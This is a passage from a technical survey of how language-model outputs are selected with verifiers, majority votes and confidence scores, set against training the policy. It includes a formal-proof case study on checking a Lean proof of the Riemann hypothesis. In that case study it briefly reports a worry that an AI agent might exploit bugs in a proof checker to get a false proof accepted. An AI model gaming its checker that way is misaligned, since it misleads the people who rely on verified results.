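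A long wait for the first pass is itself a warning. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, writes the chance that an accepted answer is wrong as

(1 − p)f / s

and estimates s as 1/N for a problem on which the first pass comes only at the Nth attempt. If f is 1% and p is small, a first pass at the fiftieth attempt has roughly an even chance of being false. This is a crude estimate, since one pass says little about the true acceptance rate, but the pattern also appeared when human experts re-marked a sample of accepted answers. The more attempts a problem had needed, the more of its accepted answers were wrong. Language-model judges underestimated the number of errors.

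### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

Stroebl and colleagues next penalized wrong answers. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost a set number of points, and finding no passing program scored 0. They drew 200 programs per exercise and replayed the search 1,000 times in random order to find the number of attempts with the highest average score.

On a single problem with a known p, an accepted answer is equally likely to be correct whether it comes on the first draw or the fiftieth. If the expected score of an accepted answer is positive, raising the limit on draws can only help, and if it is negative, the best number of draws is zero. A small but positive limit makes sense when problems vary in difficulty and the system can't tell which are hard. The first few draws solve most of the easy problems, so the ones that remain are mostly hard,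 and a pass on a hard problem is more likely to be false.

Their model of this effect uses figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Llama's programs are correct 87% of the time on the easy exercises, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on the other 42%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With those values, the search ends as follows.

| Attempt | Chance that the first pass comes here and is correct | Chance that the first pass comes here and is wrong |
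|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

From the third attempt on, a passing program is more likely to be wrong than right. If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, the system should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, it should stop after one, and if the harm is more than about five times the benefit, it should not use this model for the exercises.

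The replayed searches gave similar results. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. With further attempts, false passes became much more common for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually more common for the Code Llama and Command models, whose best number of attempts was often much higher. Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for this difference. They do not estimate how much harm a wrong program does in any real deployment, and the recommended number of attempts depends heavily on that harm. An unnoticed bug in a security system could do hundreds of times as much harm as a correct program does good, while one in a throwaway script might waste a few minutes.

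### Ways to raise the ceiling

Since the ceiling depends on t/f, a developer whose verifier gives a score can raise the ceiling by raising the acceptance threshold. A higher threshold lowers both rates, so the ceiling rises only if f falls by a larger factor than t. Suppose that in the first example a stricter threshold halves t to 0.45 and cuts f to a quarter, 0.05. The ceiling rises from 66% to 79%, and the average number of draws per search rises from 2.4 to 5.9. Halving both rates would have doubled the average number of draws and left the ceiling at 66%.

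Dorner and colleagues work out the limit of this process. A ROC curve plots t against f at every threshold, and as the threshold rises, t/f normally approaches the curve's slope at the origin. That slope sets the final ceiling for both best-of-n and rejection sampling. It depends on the few wrong answers that the verifier rates most highly, and tests with a lenient threshold reveal little about those.

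For this reason, accuracy with few draws is a poor guide to the ceiling. If two verifiers both accept 90% of correct candidates, but one has f = 0.2 and the other f = 0.02, then at p = 0.3 both give 27% accuracy with one draw, and 43% and 46% respectively with two. Their ceilings are 66% and 95%. Dorner and colleagues prove a stronger result for verifiers with adjustable thresholds. Without further knowledge of the verifier, accuracy measured up to a given budget is compatible with a final accuracy of either 0% or 100%. In their experiments with Qwen and Llama models, verifiers that performed similarly at small budgets also diverged at larger ones. A developer would learn more by marking a sample of wrong candidates by hand to measure f directly than by measuring accuracy with more draws.

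Another way to raise the ceiling is to require a candidate to pass several verifiers. Aksu shows that if their errors are independent, each one multiplies the odds again. Two verifiers like the one in the example would multiply the odds by 20.25 and raise the ceiling from 66% to 90%. But independent errors are hard to obtain. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers in Iyengar's data passed at least six of the eight judges, so many would still pass if more judges of the same kind were added.

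### Proof checkers as a nearly errorless case

The strongest reply to the ceiling argument is a verifier with almost no false acceptances, and Stroebl and colleagues themselves exempt proof checkers. If f is 0, every accepted candidate is correct, the ceiling is 100%, and the formula becomes

S_N = 1 − (1 − tp)^N

If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer (f = 0), rejecting correct ones only lengthens the search, provided it accepts some of the correct answers the policy can produce. On the hard problem with p = 0.02 and t = 0.9, 165 draws would then be enough for a 95% chance of success. With f = 0.2, no number of draws raises that chance above 8.4%.

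The number of wrong candidates a verifier accepts must be small compared with the number of correct candidates. If a policy finds a correct proof once in a million draws and the checker wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a million, about half of the accepted proofs are faulty. Proof checkers can meet this requirement because they test every step against the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

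The most prominent test of this kind of verifier was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, apart from a known "trivial" set, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found while working with the company's AI model, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that there was no conventional paper, only a four-page note and source code for Lean. The code runs to 17 million lines, far too many for a referee to read. A day later the communities of Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

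The certification relied on more than one program. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists separate checks showing that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several independently written checkers also accepted an exported copy of the proof, which could not run any code hidden in the original files.

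These precautions responded to a real weakness. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found a burst of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some users worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug when it could not find a proof, although Breitner has seen no agent try this without being asked to. He wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that, assuming standard set theory, it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche was among the programs that checked Alpöge's proof.

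Alpöge and Claude's success with the proof shows that a verifier can settle whether an answer is correct even when no person has read it in full. Few tasks outside mathematics allow this, although a program's behaviour can sometimes be stated and proved formally. Because the two worked on the proof together, their success does not measure how well independent draws would have done.

### Checking that the theorem is the right one

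Even a checker that makes no errors cannot confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis existed before the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) report in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that they wrote it for Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement.

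Other results need more caution. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, many with Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, the post counts 290 theorems with such code and finds that in about 38 cases, roughly one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" to cover the main result would have been wrong in these cases.

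A proof checker's false acceptance rate can therefore be well above zero when measured against the original question. The risk is greater when the policy writes both the statement and the proof, because each additional sample is another chance to prove something easier than what the user asked. Choosing one statement before the search removes that risk, but if that statement doesn't match the user's question, every accepted proof will answer the wrong question.

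## The case for choosing by agreement instead of a verifier

Choosing by majority vote avoids a verifier's errors and needs no tests, second model or labelled data. Counting short answers takes almost no compute once the policy has produced them. Supporters of majority voting argue that different valid lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different answers. If they are right, the most common answer is likely to be correct even when most candidates are wrong.

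### Self-consistency, then and now

The method is also called self-consistency, after *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). Wang and colleagues prompted language models to write out their reasoning, drew 40 solutions to each problem, and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5%, with a single solution at temperature zero, to 74.4%. A version of GPT-3 went from 60.1% to 78.0%. The best earlier result was 55%, from a fine-tuned GPT-3 paired with a verifier of the same size, but the models differ too much for a fair comparison between voting and verifiers. UL2-20B, a much weaker model, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

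Wang and colleagues also tried keeping the solution with the highest probability under the model, but this helped much less than voting. Weighting each vote by its solution's probability, adjusted for length, gave 74.1% accuracy on GSM8K, no better than counting the votes equally. The model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong solutions.

Voting remains common, but it helps strong models less. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that the gains on modern models level off early and sometimes reverse, and recommends reserving voting for hard problems. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested voting over five answers on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The leading models gave the same answer all five times on 89–95% of questions, and when they were wrong, they usually gave the same wrong answer five times. Voting corrected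 18 of GPT-5's answers and made none of its correct answers wrong. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it corrected 98 answers but replaced 58 correct ones with wrong ones.

### When a vote converges on the right answer

As the number of draws grows, the share of candidates giving each answer approaches the policy's probability of giving it, so the vote converges to the policy's most likely answer, called the mode. In the long run, the vote is right exactly when the mode is correct. The correct answer needs more probability than any other answer, but not necessarily more than half.

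Suppose a policy gives the correct answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. Most candidates are wrong, but the correct answer is three times as common as any other. Suppose a second policy gives the correct answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and answers that rarely repeat the remaining 10% of the time. Voting, with ties broken at random, gives the following results.

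| N | Vote correct, 30% against seven at 10% | Coverage | Vote correct, 40% against one at 50% | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 57% | 97.2% | 37% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

As the number of samples grows, the first vote becomes almost certain to succeed and the second almost certain to fail, even though the second policy has better single-sample accuracy and almost always produces a correct candidate within ten draws. A perfect verifier would succeed in both cases. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) similarly notes that any chance of a correct answer helps best-of-n, while voting requires the correct answer to be the most likely one.

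According to *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), when the correct answer is more likely than the next most likely answer by a gap Δ, a vote needs on the order of 1/Δ² draws, while best-of-n needs on the order of 1/Δ. If the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2, the vote needs about a hundred times as many draws. Best-of-n needs fewer because, with a good verifier, one correct candidate is enough, and each draw has at least a Δ chance of being correct.

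A benchmark contains some problems where voting raises accuracy and others where voting lowers it, and the two effects can grow at different speeds. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) works out every curve of average accuracy that this can produce for questions with two possible answers. In one example, the policy is right 80% of the time on three-fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 60% with one vote and rises to 63% with five. With more votes it falls back towards 60%, because accuracy on the easy questions is already near its ceiling while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. A developer who measured only one, three and five votes would expect further improvement.

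*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested voting, which selects the most common answer, on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. It drew 64 answers to each question from each of two small models. Compared with a single answer, voting lowered the chance of success on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on other questions were larger than these losses. Voting is therefore still the better choice here for someone who wants a high total score, but it is more likely to hurt than help someone who needs the answer to one hard question.

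### The plateau on MATH

As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting on a benchmark approaches the share of problems for which the policy's most likely answer is correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this share the modal-hit rate. This limit explains why voting stopped improving after about 100 samples in the experiments of Brown and colleagues. An occasional correct solution raises coverage but cannot change which answer is most common.

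Iyengar recomputed the vote from the released solutions. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, it stays near 43%, slightly above the best figure originally reported, while coverage reaches 98%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and no vote could recover those. The vote gets about 55 right, which leaves roughly 29 on which the model gives the correct answer with some regularity but a wrong one more often. Those 29 are the clearest opportunity for a verifier, because it would not have to find one good solution among thousands.

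### When the correct answer is in the minority

In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) shows how much a verifier can add on such problems. His verifier is a second language model trained to work backwards, predicting the reasoning from the problem and the answer. He scores each candidate by the probability the model assigns to its reasoning, given the problem and the candidate's answer. Training raises this probability for reasoning that led to correct answers and lowers it for reasoning that led to wrong ones.

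The policy was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, which made 32 attempts per problem. Korman counted only the problems with both correct and wrong attempts, since the selector makes no difference on the others. In Countdown, where the task is to combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target, the vote chose a wrong attempt on 24.7% of these problems and the verifier on 3.1%. On GSM8K the error rates were nearly equal, at 24.6% for the vote and 23.5% for the verifier. He then split the problems by whether correct attempts were in the minority.

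| Problems | Number | Random pick correct | Vote correct | Verifier correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct attempts in the minority | 1,387 | 19.6% | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| Countdown, correct attempts in the majority | 2,096 | 81.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| GSM8K, correct attempts in the minority | 141 | 21.7% | 19.3% | 38.3% |
| GSM8K, correct attempts in the majority | 331 | 84.8% | 99.7% | 92.7% |

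Nearly all of the verifier's advantage comes from problems on which most attempts fail. On GSM8K, the verifier gains on these problems but loses almost as much by overruling correct majorities, so replacing the vote with it achieves little. When correct attempts are in the minority, the correct answer can still be the most common one if the wrong answers differ from one another, as in the 30% example. On Countdown, a vote does twice as well as a random pick in such cases, although Korman writes that it can do no better.

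Countdown also favours this verifier because the answer is a whole arithmetic expression, which reveals much of the reasoning behind it, whereas a GSM8K answer is a single number. Nobody would need a learned verifier for Countdown in practice, because a line of code can evaluate the expression. The experiment is better evidence about where votes fail than about how well a learned verifier would do on tasks that need one.

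### Whether mistakes still scatter

The case for voting assumes that wrong answers rarely match, which may be less true of models that reason at length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else. Two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often with reasoning on, across all five benchmarks and both model sizes. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the rate rose from 38% to 51%. It also rose in all nine comparisons that could be restricted to problems both modes got wrong, so the increase does not come merely from the models failing on different problems when reasoning is on.

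A wrong answer is therefore more likely to win the vote on problems that are hard for a reasoning model, but there are fewer such problems. With reasoning on, the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight attempts were correct fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, going from one attempt to eight removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

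### Choosing by the policy's own confidence

For programs, essays and other outputs that rarely match exactly, one substitute for a vote is to choose the candidate that the policy produced with the most confidence. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure confidence by how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from uniform, averaged over the output:

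self-certainty = −(1/nV) Σ_i Σ_j log(V · p_ij)

Here n is the number of tokens in the output, V is the size of the vocabulary, and p_ij is the probability of token j at position i. With a four-token vocabulary, equal probabilities would score 0, probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% would score 0.43, and 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% would score 2.1. The calculation uses numbers that the model has already produced, so it adds almost no computation.

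With 64 solutions per MATH problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, choosing the one with the highest self-certainty was correct on 56.7% of problems, compared with 49.1% for the first usable answer and 63.4% for a majority vote. So confidence is useful, but agreement is better where answers can be counted. On programming problems, where matching answers can't be counted, choosing by self-certainty outperformed a single output at temperature zero for both models Kang and colleagues tried.

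They also combined the two signals. They ranked the N candidates by self-certainty and gave the candidate at rank r a vote of weight (N − r + 1)^p. With p = 0 this is a majority vote, and a larger p gives more weight to confident candidates. The best setting reached 64.1% on MATH, 0.7 points above majority voting. Such gains do not seem to generalise. Althoubi tried seven confidence-weighted votes on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat majority voting after correction for the number of comparisons.

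The rule can fail because a model can be confident and wrong. In Korman's GSM8K test, choosing by the policy's own probabilities was right 63.1% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a random pick. Althoubi found that in one 8-billion-parameter model, a higher answer probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong answer with reasoning on.

*Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to robot policies that produce movements as a sequence of tokens. Its method, MG-Select, runs the policy twice, once normally and once with the written instruction or the readings of the robot's own position hidden. It then picks the candidate for which the two sets of probabilities differ most. A large difference suggests that the movement depends on the current task and is not just one the policy makes by default.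 MG-Select does not rely on the movement's probability alone because fine-tuned policies often put nearly all their probability on one movement, which makes the candidates the same.

On kitchen tasks in the RoboCasa simulator, with 100 training demonstrations per task, MG-Select raised success from 40.2% to 43.7%. With 300 demonstrations, it added only 0.1 points to a base of 61.2%. Much of the largest reported improvement also depends on extra training in which the policy learns to act with inputs hidden. With that training, MG-Select reached 48.1% on the 100-demonstration tasks, while picking the most probable of four movements from the same retrained policy reached 46.8%. On a real arm with unfamiliar objects, MG-Select without the extra training succeeded in 23 of 32 trials, compared with 17 for the policy alone. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small.

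### Choosing where candidates cluster

KDPE, by Rosasco, Ceola and colleagues (2025), in *KDPE*, is closer to a vote. It works with a robot controller called Diffusion Policy. At each decision the policy draws 100 movements, and KDPE compares where each would leave the gripper at the last step before the next decision. The density at candidate i is, up to a constant,

density_i = (1/N) Σ_j exp(−d_ij²/2)

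where d_ij is the distance between candidates i and j, combining the gripper's position, its rotation and how far it is open. Near neighbours count almost fully and distant ones hardly at all. The arm carries out the movement with the highest density. Because this is one of the candidates and not an average of them, the rule does not blend a route to the left of an obstacle with a route to the right and steer into it.

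Across seven simulated tasks, KDPE raised average success from 84.9% to 88.2% with one version of the policy and from 79.3% to 81.2% with another. Choosing the least typical movement instead lowered it to 71.6% and 71.3%, respectively, so outliers were worse on average. On a real arm, KDPE picked up a plush toy in 48 of 50 trials, compared with 45 for the policy alone, and sorted cubes correctly in 44 of 100, compared with 41. Drawing and comparing the extra movements added 16 milliseconds to a decision that otherwise took 77.

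Density measures how typical a movement is for the policy, so it is a good guide only if the policy's typical movement succeeds. If 60 of the 100 candidates close the gripper a centimetre short of the mug and the rest scatter around the handle, KDPE picks one of the 60. Rosasco and colleagues accept that KDPE cannot help a poorly trained policy. They also point out that a robot in an unfamiliar position may need a rare movement to recover, which KDPE is designed to reject.

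## The case for improving the policy instead

Using a selector leaves the policy unchanged and adds the cost of generating extra candidates for every query. The alternative is to spend that money on training, so that the policy's first output is as good as the one a selector would have picked. The arguments for this are that it costs less and that training can improve the policy's outputs as much as selection does.

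### When training pays for itself

Suppose a training run costs $500,000 and makes a single output as accurate as a selector would, while the selector adds $0.05 to each query. The two options cost the same after

500,000 / 0.05 = 10 million queries

A service with a million queries a day reaches that point in ten days. An internal tool with a thousand queries a day would take 27 years, far longer than anyone keeps a model. If the developer moves to a new underlying model every six months and has to repeat the training each time, training is cheaper only above about 55,000 queries a day.

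Training can also make each output more expensive. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on mathematics, and its average response doubled from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens. If longer outputs add $0.02 to the cost of each query, training saves only $0.03 per query compared with the selector, and the break-even point rises to 16.7 million queries. A selector also works with a commercial model that the developer cannot train.

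### Reinforcement learning against a verifier

Reinforcement learning needs the verifier only during training. For each training problem, the policy writes a group of solutions and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO, a common algorithm, gives solution i the weight

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

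If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the policy has no difference between them to learn from. Training therefore depends on coverage, as selection does. If each solution has a 30% chance of being correct, a group of eight contains a correct one 94% of the time, but if the chance is 1%, this falls to 8%.

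In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, using groups of eight. Over 450 training steps, single-sample accuracy rose from 9.9% to 42.5% on those problems and from 10.2% to 28.3% on 821 problems outside the training set.

The untrained policy solved 69.1% of the 821 problems at least once in 256 attempts. Training gained 18 of the 59 points that a perfect verifier could have gained by choosing among 256 candidates, without having to draw them. This was little more than half the gain on the training problems. A selector avoids this loss when it can check the answer to the user's own question, whereas a trained policy has to generalise from other questions.

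### Distilling best-of-n into the policy

Best-of-n distillation trains a policy to produce, in one attempt, the kind of output that best-of-n would have selected. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, start from an exact formula for how selection changes the policy's probabilities. When outputs rarely repeat, it reduces to

probability under best-of-n = N × q^(N−1) × original probability

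where q is the share of the policy's outputs that score no higher than this one. With N = 8, the best output becomes eight times as likely as before. One that beats 90% of the others becomes 3.8 times as likely, and a middling one only 0.06 times as likely.

BOND brings the policy closer to these probabilities by combining imitation with reinforcement learning. It trains the policy to imitate outputs that best-of-n selected, which is all that the rejection-sampling recipe in Lambert's textbook does. It also applies reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on q, which it estimates by comparing the output with a few other samples. Imitation alone tends to spread the policy over too many outputs, while reinforcement learning alone can concentrate it on too few. In a test on summarisation, the combination came close to best-of-n by both measures of distance.

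Sessa and colleagues also show that best-of-n is the solution to a reinforcement learning problem. The reward is log q, with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The penalty has strength 1/(N − 1), so it weakens as N grows. They avoid large values of N during training by distilling best-of-2 repeatedly, since the best of two outputs from a best-of-2 policy is equivalent to the best of four from the original. Ten perfect rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024.

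On Google's Gemma models, BOND achieved a better balance between reward and distance from the original policy than standard reinforcement learning. But distillation also copies the verifier's mistakes. With the earlier verifier, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, a policy with p = 0.3 could reach at most 66% accuracy by imitating the selected answers. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an N eventually leads to overoptimisation, and repeated rounds raise the effective N quickly.

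### Whether training adds abilities

Yue and colleagues started a dispute over what reinforcement learning does to a policy. After training, single-sample accuracy on the 821 unseen problems rose, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, they found that trained policies solved more problems than untrained ones when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. They conclude that training makes a policy concentrate on solutions it could already produce and lose some of the rarer ones.

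The lists of solved problems support this. Of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the untrained policy solved 23 at least once, and the trained policy solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a stretch of programming problems, the trained policy solved 20, and the untrained policy solved all but one of those. By contrast, a policy trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had higher coverage than its starting model at every number of attempts.

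Lucky guesses could inflate the untrained policy's coverage in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems on GSM8K and for five of six on AIME, leaving out one ambiguous case. Their standard may have been generous, since one solution they print as correct reaches the right answer, 73, through two arithmetic errors of 100 that cancel out. Guessing is a much weaker objection to the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

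*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the loss occurs on problems the policy can solve but rarely does. Its explanation is that most groups of eight solutions to such a problem contain no correct one, so training may settle on a wrong approach before it finds a correct solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can expand the range of problems the policy can solve.

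*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. Yang divided each gain in single-sample accuracy into three parts. "Finishing" is answering before the token limit, and "reliability" is being right once finished. "Reach" is the gain from problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the loss from problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight. On physics problems, the average gains were 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, five still counted as new after Yang drew more samples and checked the solutions.

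Part of the gain from training can come from fitting answers within the token limit. On problems where the trained models did better under a limit of 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and their starting models scored 44%. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%. Shorter answers still save money for a company that pays by the token, even if the policy has learned nothing new.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gain in accuracy required a loss of coverage. They generated each solution with the untrained Qwen3-4B, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens. The table gives coverage on 120 AIME problems.

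| Attempts | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, with about 4% of tokens from the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The mixture kept nearly all the gain in accuracy. At 256 attempts, it had higher coverage than the trained model, but its lead over the untrained model could be due to chance. Running two models at every token makes the method impractical, but the result suggests that better training could raise accuracy without reducing coverage. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a different training method, evolution strategies, keeps broader coverage than GRPO.

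The table also shows that, with a perfect verifier, the untrained model needs about four attempts to match one attempt by the trained model. The untrained model's responses are half as long, so four of them use about twice as many tokens as one from the trained model. By 256 attempts, the trained model no longer has an advantage.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes a middle view, that reinforcement learning sharpens a policy on problems it already solves but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. The experiments by Yue, Yang and Zhang support the first claim more strongly than the second, but they used models of at most 32 billion parameters and don't show what the much larger training runs at the leading laboratories achieve. The dispute matters less than it might seem for most practical choices, because the trained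 Qwen3-4B still had the higher coverage at 16 attempts. A selector would therefore do better with the trained policy unless it could sample hundreds of candidates.

### Smaller gains from better first samples

If training improves the first output enough, a selector may add little. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (Ramesh and Huang, 2026) tested one selection system on four tasks: writing secure code, competitive programming, answering questions from documents, and planning robot movements. The policy produced 8 or 12 candidates per problem. The system discarded any that failed a basic check, such as programs that would not run, and ranked the rest by a weighted combination of test results, safety measures and model judgements.

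The experiments covered 14 combinations of task and policy. In the six where the first sample scored below 67%, selection raised the average score from 54% to 70%. In the eight where it scored above 73%, selection raised the average from 80.5% to 81.0% and lowered the score in two. A strong policy has fewer failures to correct, but that explains only part of the difference, because selection removed about a third of the weaker group's shortfall from a perfect score and about 3% of the stronger group's.

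One cause was a lack of variety among the candidates. On the robot task, Gemma 4 produced identical plans in 13 of 15 scenes, which left nothing to choose between. The selector's design also mattered. In competitive programming, picking the program that passed the most tests beat the full weighted system with both policies, by 67.6% to 65.6% with one and 60.1% to 58.7% with the other.

These results are suggestive, but they compare different policies rather than following one policy through training. An unlucky first sample also lowers the starting score and inflates the gain, which exaggerates the pattern, especially on tasks with only 15 or 25 problems. In the AIME figures, which follow one policy, the gain shrinks much less. A perfect verifier choosing among four attempts would add 10.5 points to the untrained Qwen3-4B's accuracy and 9.8 points to the trained model's. Training nearly doubled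 the model's accuracy, but the model still failed most of the problems, so selection could add almost as much as before.

### Training a policy to be selected from

A developer who intends to use a selector anyway can train the policy with that in mind. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, change the objective of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of one output. Their method maximises the expected reward of the output that best-of-n selects. On a problem with single-sample accuracy p and a perfect verifier, the two objectives are

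ordinary: p

inference-aware: 1 − (1 − p)^N

The second is the coverage formula. Its slope, N(1 − p)^(N−1), measures the benefit of a small increase in p. With N = 32, the slope is about 23 at p = 0.01 and about 0.0005 at p = 0.3, whereas under the ordinary objective it is 1 at both. The new objective therefore gives more weight to finding an occasional solution to a hard problem than to becoming more reliable on one that 32 attempts will almost certainly solve.

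Ordinary training may leave a selector with less to choose from. Suppose one method solves 60% of problems, another solves the other 40%, and the policy cannot tell in advance which to use. Always using the first method maximises single-sample accuracy, at 60%. Choosing between the methods at random lowers single-sample accuracy to 50%, but raises coverage with eight attempts from 60% to 99.6%.

Chow and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B, a model now well out of date. On MATH, training with a learned verifier raised best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8%. A separate version that used the true answers as its verifier during training raised coverage at 32 attempts from 60.0% to 67.0%. In programming, the best version raised coverage at 16 attempts from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%. Ordinary training also slightly reduced coverage on MATH.

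The best-of-32 gain came largely from better individual samples. Training raised single-sample accuracy from 22% to 26%, while choosing among 32 candidates added just under five points both before and after training. The versions trained on true answers did substantially worse in best-of-32 than the one trained with the verifier that later made the selection. A developer who uses this method therefore has to choose a verifier before training, and may have to retrain after replacing it.

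## Whether the verifier knows something the policy does not

Unit tests give a selector information that the policy did not have when it wrote the program, because running the code shows what it does. A language-model judge usually doesn't run the code and relies on what it learned in training. A model that judges its own answers has the same training as the policy, but it can still help if checking an answer takes less work than producing one. A model that often fails to complete a Sudoku may reliably spot a repeated digit in a finished grid. But if it has learned the wrong date for a battle, asking it to check the date is unlikely to help.

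A judge that has information the policy lacks may improve the results by working out the answer itself. In that case, a user could put the question directly to the judge without generating candidates.

### What 37 models gained from checking

The generation-verification gap is the improvement that comes from filtering a model's outputs through a verifier. Song and colleagues studied it mainly in models that checked their own answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) recount that the gap grew with pre-training compute, and that models could improve their own answers to Sudoku but not to factual recall questions.

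Song and colleagues tested only base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions or to reason. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models, some base and some further trained, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had them check one another's answers as well as their own. The nine benchmarks ranged from logic puzzles to competition mathematics and general knowledge. The verifier received a problem and an answer, reasoned about them in writing, and returned "correct" or "incorrect". Lu and colleagues then calculated

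verifier gain = precision − single-sample accuracy

where precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. If a policy is right 60% of the time and 80% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 20 points. On a single problem, precision is the precision ceiling, so the gain is the most that rejection sampling can add. Lu and colleagues compared this figure with actual rejection sampling for 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a larger calculated gain also improved more in practice.

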